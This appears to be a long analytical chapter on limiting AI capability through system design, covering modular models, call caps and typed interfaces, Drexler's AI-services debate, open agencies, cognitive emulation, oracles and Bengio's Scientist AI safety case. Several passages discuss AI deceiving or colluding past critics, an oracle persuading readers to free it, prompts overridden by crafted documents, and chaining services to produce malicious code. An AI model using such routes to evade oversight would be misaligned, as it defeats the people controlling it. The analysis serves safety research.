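The parts of a mixture-of-experts model don't necessarily have separate abilities. Some of the model's layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Developers normally train the experts and the router together to reduce one overall error, and nothing in this process assigns each expert a subject. The ability to program may be spread across most of the experts, and an expert that is useful for programming may also be useful for recipes. Deleting one expert could slightly damage many abilities without removing any of them.

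The experts also pass on long lists of numbers that have meaning only within that network, so nobody can give a single expert a task and test it separately. A mixture-of-experts model therefore counts as one component, however many experts it has.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a version whose experts are real modules. Each owner of a private dataset takes a copy of a public model with 7 billion weights and trains it further on 50 billion tokens of their own data. The developers then join the experts into one model without needing to pool the data. The largest combined model has eight experts and 37 billion weights, of which it uses 20 billion for each token.

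The developers can also train the router on a further 5 billion tokens. In a version with experts for general text, mathematics, educational text and code, this raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8, so the experts worked together nearly as well without the extra training.

If a data owner withdraws, the developers can remove that owner's expert. No other expert has trained on that owner's data, so the model should lose what it learned from the data, unless other datasets contain the same information. The separation is cleaner than in the modular pre-training of Roland and colleagues, where unlabelled material can leak into the shared weights.

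A weakness of both designs is that removing a module doesn't change the shared part of the model. If the public model has learned to program from ordinary web pages, the system can still program after the code expert is deleted, but less well. A designer who wants a firm limit has to apply it to the shared part too, and then determine what the remaining modules can do together.

### Calls, interfaces and routing

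A designer can recover a limit on the whole by restricting how the components work together. One way is to cap the number of calls. If no call succeeds with probability above $q$, whatever has happened in the earlier calls, then the chance of any success in $k$ calls is at most

$$kq.$$

Three calls to the generator with a 1% success rate therefore have a total chance of success of at most 3%. For 300 calls, keeping the total at or below 1% requires a $q$ of at most one in 30,000, and testers would need about 90,000 failures in a row to establish that. A cap on calls works well when it is very low or when the limit on each call is structural, but it does little when the only evidence of a component's limits is a few hundred failed tests.

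The cap on calls has to cover the whole system, because ten components with 30 calls each can make as many attempts as one component with 300. It is separate from a limit on computation, since even a call that uses little computation may be enough to try another answer.

The designer can also restrict what the components send to each other. A free-text interface accepts any message, while a typed interface accepts only values of a stated kind, such as a date or one of 50 language codes. Suppose one component helps another by sending it at most $b$ bits in total. The second component could have guessed those bits with probability $2^{-b}$, so the help can multiply its chance of success by at most $2^b$:

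$$P(\text{with help}) \le 2^{b}\,P(\text{without help}).$$

Ten yes-or-no answers can therefore raise a one-in-a-billion chance to at most about one in a million. A message of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 16,600 bits, so the formula gives no useful limit for it.

Besides keeping messages short, a type can guarantee the conditions under which a component was tested or verified. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes ways to combine verified tools, notes that the other components have to respect those conditions. For example, an engineer may have proved that a file reader is safe if it receives only the names of files from the current job. If another component can send the reader any name, the proof no longer guarantees safety. A type that allows only names from that job's list prevents this.

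The remaining choice is between fixed routing, where ordinary code selects which component runs next, and free routing, where a model does. In Zarov and colleagues' system, which uses free routing, the lead agent chooses which specialists to create and which tools they get. Fixed routing gives the designer a definite list of connections to examine.

Spera describes a way to work out what such a system can reach. The designer lists the abilities already present and the rules by which some abilities produce others. A program then adds every ability whose prerequisites are all on the list, and repeats this until nothing changes:

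$$A_{i+1} = A_i \cup \{\,t : \text{some rule } S \Rightarrow t \text{ has } S \subseteq A_i\,\}.$$

A computer can do this quickly even for a large system, and the list contains every ability that the rules allow. The difficulty is writing down all the rules. This is realistic for a booking system where, say, a price and a visa check together allow a flight reservation, but not for two language models that exchange free text, because nobody knows everything that one could do with a message from the other. Spera works for Minerva CQ, which has a provisional patent on the method, and so has a commercial interest in it.

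| Design | Does it restore a limit on the whole? |
|---|---|
| Fixed routing with free text | Not on what the components can produce, since one message can contain a whole task |
| Free routing with narrow types | Yes, if there is also a cap on calls |
| Fixed routing with narrow types | Yes, if the list of rules is complete and the code has no serious bugs |
| A cap on calls with free text | Only if the limit on each call already covers every possible message |

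Restricting the interfaces is therefore usually more important than fixing the route. Fixing the route still makes the analysis much easier, because the designer has fewer combinations to consider.

### The translation service with two partners

Suppose the translation service calls two other services to handle spreadsheets. One takes a description in English and writes the formula or short script that a table needs. The other runs that code and reports any error. Suppose the translation model can't program, and the service that writes the code understands only English.

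A customer who writes only French could now describe a malicious program and ask for a translation. The translation model would put the description into English, the script writer would turn it into code, and the testing service would report any errors. If the system tried again after each error, it would be searching for a working program, with the testing service as its checker. If the script writer refused the whole request, the customer could divide it among several tables. The translation model still couldn't program, but that would no longer be a reason to believe the service can't write malicious code.

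The owner can prevent this by replacing the free-text request with a form. The form specifies one of 40 approved functions, such as a sum or an average, and a range of cells. Ordinary code builds the formula from the form, so every possible formula applies an approved function to part of a table. The owner can check once that none of the 40 functions can open a file or run a program. The testing service returns only "pass" or "fail", and the system makes at most three attempts for each table.

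The owner can then claim that the two partners add no ability to write malicious programs, whatever the document contains. The translation is still free text, so the claim for the whole service also depends on the translation model's limit. The new design is also less useful, because a customer who needs an unusual formula must write it by hand.

None of this covers services that the owner doesn't control. A customer can paste an English translation into someone else's programming assistant and bring the result back, which restores the free-text connection that the owner removed. The owner can't cap those calls or choose their types, and can only make claims about how much the translation service adds. It may add little if the assistant already reads French, but the owner would have to test this with the assistants that customers can use, and retest as those assistants improve. The problem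 grows with the number of services on offer, which matters for Drexler's proposal to supply general abilities through many of them.

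## Organising AI as a set of services

Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services as a way to get general abilities without building a single agent. The abilities would come from a large and growing collection of systems, each built for a particular kind of task. He developed the idea between 2016 and 2018, when most writing about advanced AI assumed a single agent that would improve its own design, get better at improving it and end up far more capable than people. That picture goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s.

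### Tasks that end

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In a 2019 summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah defined the term more tightly, as a task that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a contract qualifies because it turns one document into another and can be limited to, say, five minutes on one computer. Making a company as much money as possible isn't a service in this sense, because there is always more money to make and the job has no end date.

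Drexler expects these bounds to remove a familiar reason for worry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and to stay in operation. Whether that is so depends on how long the job lasts. Suppose a system can spend effort worth $c$ on getting hold of extra computers, that this takes $\tau$ hours, and that the computers then improve its results by $g$ per hour. In a job lasting $H$ hours, the effort pays only if

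$$g\,(H-\tau) > c.$$

A translation job with a five-minute limit ends before the new computers arrive, but a system with ten years to run a company could easily meet the condition.

This argument is about what a system tends to do. A translation model may be able to rent computers but have no use for them in the next five minutes. The argument also assumes that training produces a system that pursues the task its designers intended, and Shah still worried that training could produce systems with other aims. The caps on time and resources hold whatever the system is trying to do, so a designer who needs an upper bound on capability can rely on them but not on the system's lack of a motive.

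### New abilities on demand

A collection of narrow services would always have gaps. Drexler argues that other services can fill them, because building a new service is itself a task. If a customer wants translations from a language that no service covers, one service interprets the request and asks questions about it. Others propose a design, train it, criticise it and test it. After release, further services monitor the product and collect complaints for the next version. Drexler calls such a collection comprehensive because, by extending itself, it can eventually perform any task that AI can perform.

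Something has to match each request to a service. Drexler suggests representing both as vectors, or long lists of numbers, arranged so that similar tasks lie close together. If $q$ is the vector for the request and $k_i$ the vector for service $i$, the system picks the service with the highest

$$\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k_i\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. If no service scores well, the request goes to the services that build new ones.

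The same approach is supposed to speed up AI research without a self-improving agent. AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as designing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and planning chips, and none of them requires general intelligence. As AI takes over more of these jobs, better tools help to build better tools, and progress could become very fast. The technology improves as a whole, without any single system having to rewrite itself. By 2017, researchers had already used programs to discover new network designs and training rules.

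Drexler argues that AI will gradually take over AI research, because AI will gradually become able to do every human task and AI research is made up of human tasks. The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't settle whether many specialised models or one general model will do the work.

Like the translation service that keeps no memory between jobs, each service would run as a fixed version until its developers released a new one. Learning in one central place is also quicker. If 100,000 cars on the road send their records to the developer, the fleet collects a year's worth of driving in just over five minutes. A car that learned only from its own journeys would need a year to collect as much.

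Agents can be products in this scheme. The development services could build an agent that drives a car, just as they could build a translator. The agent would be given a destination and a fixed set of skills, and it would have no part in designing its successor. Drexler claims that progress doesn't require a general agent, because everything such an agent would be useful for is already available as a service.

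The capabilities of a comprehensive set of AI services are hard to predict. Drexler writes that "comprehensive" means in effect the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence, so the collection as a whole has no useful upper limit beyond what its development services can build with the time and money they get. Only individual services can be limited, and only if they can't order new services. To limit the translation service, its owner would have to cut it off from the development services, so that a request for Basque waits until someone has approved, built and tested a version that handles Basque.

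### Broad knowledge in a narrow job

One might expect a narrow service to need narrow knowledge. Drexler disagrees, and uses translation to show why. A good translator of arbitrary documents has to know about chemistry, history, sport, law and what people are likely to mean. More knowledge would go on improving the translations almost without limit, and yet the job would stay the same: text goes in and its translation comes out. In a programmer's notation, the service is a function

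$$T : \text{string} \to \text{string}.$$

In 2016 Google trained a single network to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It had 278 million weights, no more than Google's networks for a single pair, and came reasonably close to the best of them in quality. The network represented sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever their language, which suggests that it had learned something about meaning and not just how to match phrases. The training examples, the measure of error and the limits on computation defined the task implicitly, without a formal definition of translation or a list of things the network was not to do.

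Drexler is right that knowledge of the world doesn't bring goals with it, and the translators of 2016 are a fair example. Writing a translator as a function from text to text doesn't show that its job is narrow, because a chatbot is also such a function. Google's early network kept to translation because it had trained only on pairs of sentences. When Google moved its translator to general Gemini models in 2025, the service was still a function from text to text, but it sometimes answered a question instead of translating it. So a system with broad knowledge can have a narrow job, but its training or restrictions around the model have to keep the job narrow.

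### A forecast and a piece of advice

Drexler's report forecasts that AI will develop as an expanding set of services, because it was already developing that way and because general agents would be harder to build and no more useful. The report also advises developers to keep to this pattern deliberately, perhaps with the help of written guidelines. Drexler considers it fortunate that the forecast and the advice agree, since people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures don't slow them down.

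If general agents turn out to be easy to build and very useful, Drexler's forecast is wrong, but his advice may be more important than before, although following it would then mean giving up some of what those agents offer. Drexler's report also concedes a large exception to its forecast, which is that so many people want to build a general agent that someone probably will unless others actively prevent it. It also concedes that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Its claim is that highly capable services would come before general agents, and that people could use those services to prepare.

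### Whether one system would do better

Shah thought the forecast underrated integration. In computer vision and language, researchers had spent years building systems out of separate parts, and then a single network trained end to end did better than all of them. Shah accepted that services would come first, since structured systems need less computation, but expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing Drexler's report the same year, concluded that if services are less effective than a unified agent, there will be pressure to build the agent.

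Drexler replied to Shah by email that the advantage of the single agent is an illusion. People imagine it as simple because they treat it as a closed box, but something in the box still has to do chemistry, accounting and customer relations, and combining these jobs in one agent doesn't make them easier. Drexler had also argued that separate training produces more reliable skills. A network that learns to drive only by driving will rarely see a child run after a ball, whereas a separate model of human behaviour could learn about this from playgrounds.

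Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected more specifically that many tasks don't divide up. To write an essay about someone's ideas, Ngo had to keep a general impression of them in mind, revise it constantly and draw on varied background knowledge. It is hard to see where the boundary between an understanding service and a writing service would go. Dividing the work in ways that people can follow might also be a handicap, because people aren't clever enough to find the best division. Ngo added that if any internal division of labour counted, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the term would no longer imply anything about safety.

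Boundaries between services that start out clear could also blur over time. A commenter on Shah's summary described a language service that supplies several text classifiers, an auto-correction service for keyboards and a translator. Each of these would work better if its errors could be used to adjust the language service. Shah agreed that this would make their shared representations more specialised and harder for people to read. Testing one service alone would then be less informative, even though the services would still have separate names.

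The critics have had the stronger case on this question. Drexler's playground argument is good, but it supports learning from broad data more than it supports separate components, and a general model's training data covers nearly everything, including playgrounds. In 2021, Shah stated the objection more precisely, in a form I find hard to improve on. Shah argued that at any given time, structured systems do the hardest tasks AI can do, and that as data and computation grow, single models become able to do those tasks and structured systems are used for harder ones.

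 Kim and colleagues' finding that extra agents seldom help once a single agent scores above about 45% fits this pattern.

### Whether the whole could become an agent

Even if every service is bounded, the collection might pursue a long-term goal. Drexler's first defence draws on rational choice theory. A consistent decision-maker acts as if it were maximising a single quantity, but a group of them generally doesn't. Its members can compete, criticise one another or fail to cooperate, and a client who distrusts one service can consult a competing one.

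The defence depends on the services not conspiring. Drexler lists conditions that make conspiracy easier, such as a small number of participants with similar histories who deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do. A designer can arrange the opposite, with many different critics that see one proposal each and remember nothing afterwards. If each of five critics independently has a 50% chance of spotting a deceptive plan, the plan gets past all of them with probability

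$$(1-0.5)^5 \approx 0.03.$$

If the five are copies of one model and all have the same blind spot, the figure could be as high as 50%. The calculation is therefore meaningful only if the five are actually diverse, which a designer would have to measure.

Ngo thought the danger lay in the service that coordinates the others. It would need a broad understanding of the world to combine services for an unfamiliar task, and it might need to run for months to carry out a complicated plan, so it would lose the safety benefit of short jobs. Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice only slows decisions down, and a company that removes the chief executive might give the AI a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

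Shah was less worried about the executive. People follow a navigation app almost all the time but still notice when it sends them down a closed road. Checking a plan also takes much less time than making one. Drexler similarly expected people to hand over decisions where speed is critical, as in a battle, but to keep strategic ones, where they have time to judge the advice.

The computer engineer Wei Dai put the problem more simply in the discussion of Shah's summary. Someone could connect a service that makes plans to a service that carries them out and give both access to the internet, and the result would be very like a general agent. Shah answered that people could still read the plan before it went into effect, which isn't possible when the planning happens inside one opaque system. This is an advantage only while somebody reads the plans. Nothing in the services prevents an owner from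 removing that step, so human review is weak support for an upper bound.

Shah also doubted that fixed weights keep a service from learning. A system with access to outside memory can learn and plan while it works. It could get good at something harmful by reading the relevant textbooks, without first trying and failing. The experiments on filtered training data support this on a small scale. Models trained on data that left out certain areas of biology answered questions about those areas well when the prompt contained a summary.

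### Services in the wrong hands

Nobody in this debate thought that services would prevent misuse. Drexler warns that they could help criminals, make dangerous agents easier to build and produce entertainment that people find hard to resist. One example is XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers trained it to form emotional bonds with users and to make conversations last as long as possible. XiaoIce had a well-defined task and did it well, which illustrates that even an entirely predictable service can be bad for its users.

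Drexler's remedy is to use advanced services for defence. They could find security flaws, detect attackers and check new systems before release, so that the world would be ready by the time someone built a dangerous agent. Dai doubted that there would be time to prepare, because if planning and design services were good enough to protect the world, someone could use them to build the agent straight away.

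Dai also thought the services would arrive in an unhelpful order. Many harmful ones need only narrow technical skill, while a service that judges how a new technology will disrupt society needs wide general understanding and has few past cases to learn from. Shah had suggested building such a protective service but acknowledged having no detailed account of how to do it. Dai's argument is not quantitative, but it shows that Drexler's remedy requires predicting when each ability will appear, and such predictions are among the hardest to make.

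A market in services makes the problem of combination worse, because customers can connect a thousand independent services however they like. Drexler acknowledges that combinations may produce unintended behaviour and calls for research on the conditions that lead to it.

### What general language models did to the forecast

Drexler's report came out in January 2019. A month later, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, one of the first language models to show several skills without separate training for each. Drexler reassessed the services model in 2023 and judged that it still fitted events quite well, though the technology had turned out very differently from anything in the report.

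The largest change was that one model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, whereas Drexler had pictured specialised systems behind specialised services. Drexler took from this a new principle, that general ability makes it easier to fill a narrow role, since developers can adapt one model to a task with some extra training or even a paragraph of instructions. Drexler also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened the argument that a single general system would be too complicated, and that general agents seemed closer than he had thought.

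| Expectation in 2019 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate systems learn separate skills | Mostly wrong: one general model covers many services |
| General agents come late and offer little extra | Wrong: developers turned general models into agents by adding tools and a loop |
| Large jobs go to coordinated components | Partly right: many products combine several calls, often to the same model |
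| Developers train centrally and release fixed versions | Mostly right, though stored notes and long prompts let a fixed model do new things |
| AI speeds up AI research without rewriting itself | Right about the absence of self-rewriting, wrong about the specialised tools |
| AI learns from text what people approve of | Right: language models can predict this fairly well |

The strongest evidence against Drexler's forecast comes from the agents of 2025 and 2026. He expected the incentives to build general agents to be surprisingly weak, but agents based on general models now do software tasks that take skilled people many hours. To assess how close AI is to automating AI research, METR tests one of these general models rather than a collection of research tools.

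In another way, current products look much as Drexler described. ChatGPT combines several models with other software, and Zarov and colleagues' lead agent and specialists are arranged like the services in Drexler's report. But those specialists all run on the same weights, whereas Drexler expected separate systems.

That difference matters a great deal for prediction. Let $M$ be a general model and $p$ the instructions that give it the role of translator. If a user can override $p$ with a cleverly worded document, then for any task $T$ that needs no extra tools, the capability of the translator is close to that of the model:

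$$C(M_p, T) \approx C(M, T).$$

A service with its own narrowly trained network can lack an ability that a service made from a general model and a prompt would usually have but tend not to use. AI is now largely organised as Drexler predicted, but without the limits that separate training would have put on each service. The remaining limits are restrictions on each call's tools, token budget and output format.

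The shared model also weakens the argument about critics. Drexler suggested in 2023 that developers could diversify language models through training, reinforcement learning and prompting. Different training may well produce different blind spots. Giving one model five different prompts is much easier, but it is a much less convincing way to get five distinct critics.

### Open agencies and cognitive emulation

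Around the time of the reassessment, three proposals offered ways to get some of the benefits of services even though general models already existed. All three were motivated by distrust of the single opaque agent, but they make different things predictable.

Drexler's 2023 open agency model is the proposal closest to comprehensive AI services. It accepts that the components may be powerful general models and focuses on how to divide a large project among them. Several models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and separate systems carry it out in limited steps while others monitor the results. "Agency" here means an organisation, like a government department, and it is "open" because people can see what passes between its parts. The roles are more stable than those in the shifting market of services described in the 2019 report.

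A person who runs such an agency can predict which steps it will take next, because someone has approved them. But the model gives no upper bound on what the planners could do, since a planner that can write malicious code keeps that ability when it becomes part of the agency.

David Dalrymple's open agency architecture, from late 2022, has a similar name but aims at mathematical guarantees. It became the basis for Guaranteed Safe AI and for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The verifier's proof would make the effects of the system's actions predictable, to the extent that the world model is accurate.

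Conjecture, an AI company in London, came closest to addressing how to predict capability. In early 2023 its founders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, proposed cognitive emulation, which means building systems that reason as people do, in steps people can follow. The aim was to know in advance what a system can and can't do. Such a system would be good at chess for the same reasons a person is, and so would have roughly a person's strengths and weaknesses. Users could then rely on what they already know about people, instead of having to test an unfamiliar kind of mind to discover its abilities.

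This goal is attractive, but it faces two problems. If the individual steps run on a general language model, someone has to show that the model does only what its step requires, and the written steps are not evidence of that. Steps that are each within a person's ability can also combine into something beyond any person's ability. For example, a person can check one possible flaw in a program, but no person can check ten million overnight, as a system could. A bound based on human ability therefore also needs a cap on speed and on the number of copies.

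By the end of 2024, Conjecture was describing its work as "cognitive software". Developers would write the structure of a task as a program and use language models for parts of it, so that people could inspect and correct the reasoning. The company's roadmap presented this as a series of stages still to be completed. The approach is a sensible way to build software, and many developers work similarly without having heard of cognitive emulation, but it is less ambitious than trying to know a general system's limits in advance.

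The three would provide the translation service in very different ways. In an open agency, several models would draft a translation of a contract, others would look for mistakes and a lawyer would choose the final version. The open agency architecture would need a formal statement of what makes a translation acceptable, which nobody knows how to write. A cognitive emulation would follow a translator's method. It would find the legal terms, look them up, draft each clause, compare it with the original and record every step.

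| Proposal | What it would make predictable | What it leaves open | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open agency model | Which plans go ahead, and in what steps | What the models inside can do | Remains a general model of how to organise AI |
| Open agency architecture | Effects that the world model covers | Effects that the world model misses | Led to ARIA's programme, now mainly about secure software |
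| Cognitive emulation | Which abilities the system has | What many fast, human-like steps add up to | Became a plan for "cognitive software" |

Cognitive emulation would in principle give the strongest support to an owner's claim that the service can't write malicious code, but so far it gives the least, because its steps still run on models that can program. The open agency would at least have a lawyer review the model's output before it reached the customer, and the lawyer would probably notice code in a lease.

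## Building a predictor that does not act

Open agencies divide the work of acting among several systems. An older idea is to build an AI that only answers questions and leave all the acting to people.

Holden Karnofsky called such a system a tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. In this account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows people that action and its likely effects, while an agent carries it out. Most software keeps calculating and acting separate, and Karnofsky expected that designers of a very capable AI could do the same. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend what to collect.

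An oracle AI also acts only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed ways to control an oracle and concluded that even this was a considerable challenge. An oracle with aims of its own could pursue them through its answers, for example by persuading its readers to connect it to the internet. Karnofsky objected that writers on oracles assumed an oracle was an agent locked in a box, whereas a tool would have no aims to pursue. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute still classed tool AI as a kind of oracle.

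Karnofsky could cite ordinary software as evidence that tools have no aims. That evidence doesn't apply to a neural network trained on human writing, because its designers never specified what it learned.

### From a claim to a probability

Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build Scientist AI, a predictor without aims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the design, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gave the full safety argument. The later paper traces the danger to "implicit agency", or goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. A model can pick it up from imitating people, who have drives such as self-preservation, or from training that rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

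The design has four parts.

In **contextualisation**, software rewrites every source before training as a statement that is definitely true or false. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems become plain facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website has an FAQ containing the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The training data would record only that this claim appeared in the FAQ in 2025, which is true.

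**The predictor.** A neural network learns to estimate the probability that a statement $y$ is true, given some context $x$. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ records and $P_0$ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. The prior favours explanations with short descriptions.

Suppose a drug has a 10% prior probability of working, and its manufacturer claims in a brochure that it works. If the manufacturer would make this claim 95% of the time for a drug that works and 90% of the time for one that doesn't, the brochure raises the probability only to 10.5%. A successful blinded trial would raise it from 10% to 64%, if such trials succeed 80% of the time for drugs that work and 5% of the time for drugs that don't. Unlike a language model trained to continue the brochure, which learns to write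 like the manufacturer, the predictor has to explain why the manufacturer wrote it.

**The explainer.** Exact posteriors are far too expensive to compute, so a second model proposes intermediate statements that may help, much as a proof sketch helps someone judge a conjecture. The predictor estimates whether these statements are true, and the system averages over $K$ samples:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(y \mid x, z_k),$$

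where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate and $z_k$ is one sampled set of statements with their truth values. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed something, the explainer has to include the claim itself among the statements. The predictor therefore gets practice at judging what is true even in subjects where its data contain only people's opinions.

**The scaffold and guardrail.** Ordinary code passes questions to the predictor and decides whether to release the answers. People first define a harmful event $H$. For each answer $q$, the guardrail asks the predictor how likely $H$ is if the scaffold releases $q$ and how likely it is if the scaffold withholds it. It withholds the answer if

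$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha,$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds and $\alpha$ is a threshold that people set.

An answer can also change the thing it predicts. Suppose the chance of a run on a bank is 10% if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast of probability $q$ changes that chance to $0.1 + 0.8q$. Only a forecast of 50% remains accurate after publication, since $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. If $H$ is a bank run, releasing that forecast raises the log-odds of $H$ by about 2.2, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold it. In other cases, several different forecasts would each be accurate once published. The scaffold then has to choose among them by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the least harmful.

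### Consequence-invariance

The central requirement on training is consequence-invariance, which means that developers never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The predictor still learns to forecast those consequences, and training corrects it when its forecasts differ from the posterior.

If developers test two bank forecasters on the public and keep the one whose forecasts come true more often, they may be selecting the one that causes bank runs. Consequence-invariance requires them to choose by how well each forecaster fits the fixed dataset. They may add what happened after release to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records. This rule is demanding for a company because it forbids the common practice of keeping whichever version customers like best.

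Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let $\sigma$ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

for every such $\sigma$, and a training objective $J$ is consequence-invariant if it gives $Q$ and its rearranged version the same score.

Their example is a counter that starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time, partly under the influence of published forecasts. Let $b(z)$ be the amount by which the predicted probability of a step to the right exceeds one half when the counter is at $z$. Swapping left and right is an allowed rearrangement, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

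$$b(-z) = -b(z).$$

A predictor that steers the counter towards 5 breaks this condition, because it pushes right at both 3 and −3, but one that steers towards zero satisfies it. The condition also has no effect on futures that the past already determines. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and add that the condition is difficult to test from a system's behaviour. They prove that the exact posterior satisfies it, but the trained predictor only approximates the posterior and may not satisfy it.

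### The bound on dangerous predictors

An approximation to an honest predictor could still be dangerous if its errors repeatedly led the guardrail to release harmful answers. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with withholding every answer. They measure this increase with the exact posterior, so whether a predictor counts as dangerous depends on what can be inferred from the data.

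They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. The main theorem states that at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band among the random networks from which training starts. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction in any band. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, since it averages over the bands. Showing that the two quantities are small is harder, and nobody can calculate either directly.

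The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small applies to harms that need many coordinated errors. Suppose the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors in a band make any one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

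An appendix gives a geometric version. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, roughly one for each possible question, of which $m$ matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, an average share $m/d$ of the squared error falls on those $m$ dimensions. The chance that the share reaches some higher level $v$ is at most

$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m/d} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right].$$

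With a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter, the average share is 1%. The chance that it reaches even 2% is below $10^{-849}$.

These tiny numbers depend on errors being independent or pointing in random directions. Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and don't assume independence in the theorem. But neural networks generalise, so one mistake in what a network has learned can produce thousands of related errors. If one predictor in a million has learned a wrong account of how depression develops, and this alone causes all 10,000 misjudgements, the dangerous fraction is at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect such broad errors to raise the loss and move the predictor to a different band. That doesn't reduce $R_{\text{shell}}$, the dangerous fraction in the worst band, although a sharper bound in the appendix weights each band by how often training visits it.

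The guardrail could also fail because the predictor is ignorant. The guardrail's rule compares two estimates of harm, so if the predictor gives the same estimate whatever the chatbot does, the guardrail will find no increase and block nothing. A designer could guard against this by also requiring the estimated harm to be below a fixed low level. The guardrail would then block everything if the predictor were an untrained network that answers 50% to every question.

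Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect a small $C_{\text{bad}}$. If no training signal depends on the effects of the answers, training can favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't rule out the accident. Bengio and colleagues suggest that red teams search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Testers also can't simply sample the low-loss bands, which matter most, because random networks almost never have a low loss.

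The theorem doesn't establish that a guardrail would be good enough even if it used the exact posterior. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of $H$ by 0.01, which is well below any likely threshold. If the effects add up, the odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and a one-in-a-million risk becomes about a 2% risk. The scaffold would therefore need a limit on the total risk as well as a threshold for each answer.

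### What the safety case leaves out

The safety case covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the case rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee.

| Outside the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone uses accurate answers to plan an attack |
| Honest error | The data contain no sign that a new drug is toxic |
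| Agents built on the predictor | A program carries out whatever action the predictor rates highest |
| Hostile questions | A user words a question so that the predictor underestimates harm |
| Several predictors together | One predictor's forecasts influence another's |
| A rigged prior or dataset | Someone selects the records so that the posterior itself is harmful |

Much of the system also hasn't been built. Bengio and colleagues list what contextualisation must achieve but give no algorithm for it, although their whole argument depends on it. The software would have to decide, across billions of documents, whether each number in a scientific paper is a measurement or only a researcher's report of one. Bengio and colleagues also believe that developers can write a consequence-invariant training objective, but they don't specify one. The predictor can't start from an existing language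 model without losing the guarantees, because such a model has already learned to imitate people.

Another gap is that a network may have knowledge that doesn't show in its answers. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The 2026 paper concedes that a hidden process in the weights could give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. The theorem is supposed to show that such a process is improbable, so the argument again depends on dangerous predictors being rare.

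The 2026 paper proposes experiments but reports none. In an experiment described on LawZero's research page, ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights could detect that researchers had disturbed their internal signals and identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The result is relevant to whether a model could notice that it is in training, but the experiment doesn't test a Scientist AI predictor. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio described two planned lines of work. One is to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other is to fine-tune existing open-weight models. This would lose the guarantees but could quickly show whether honesty improves.

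### Having no goals and having few abilities

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it establishes only a tendency, that the predictor has no goals, and puts almost no upper bound on what the predictor can do. LawZero describes agency as resting on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

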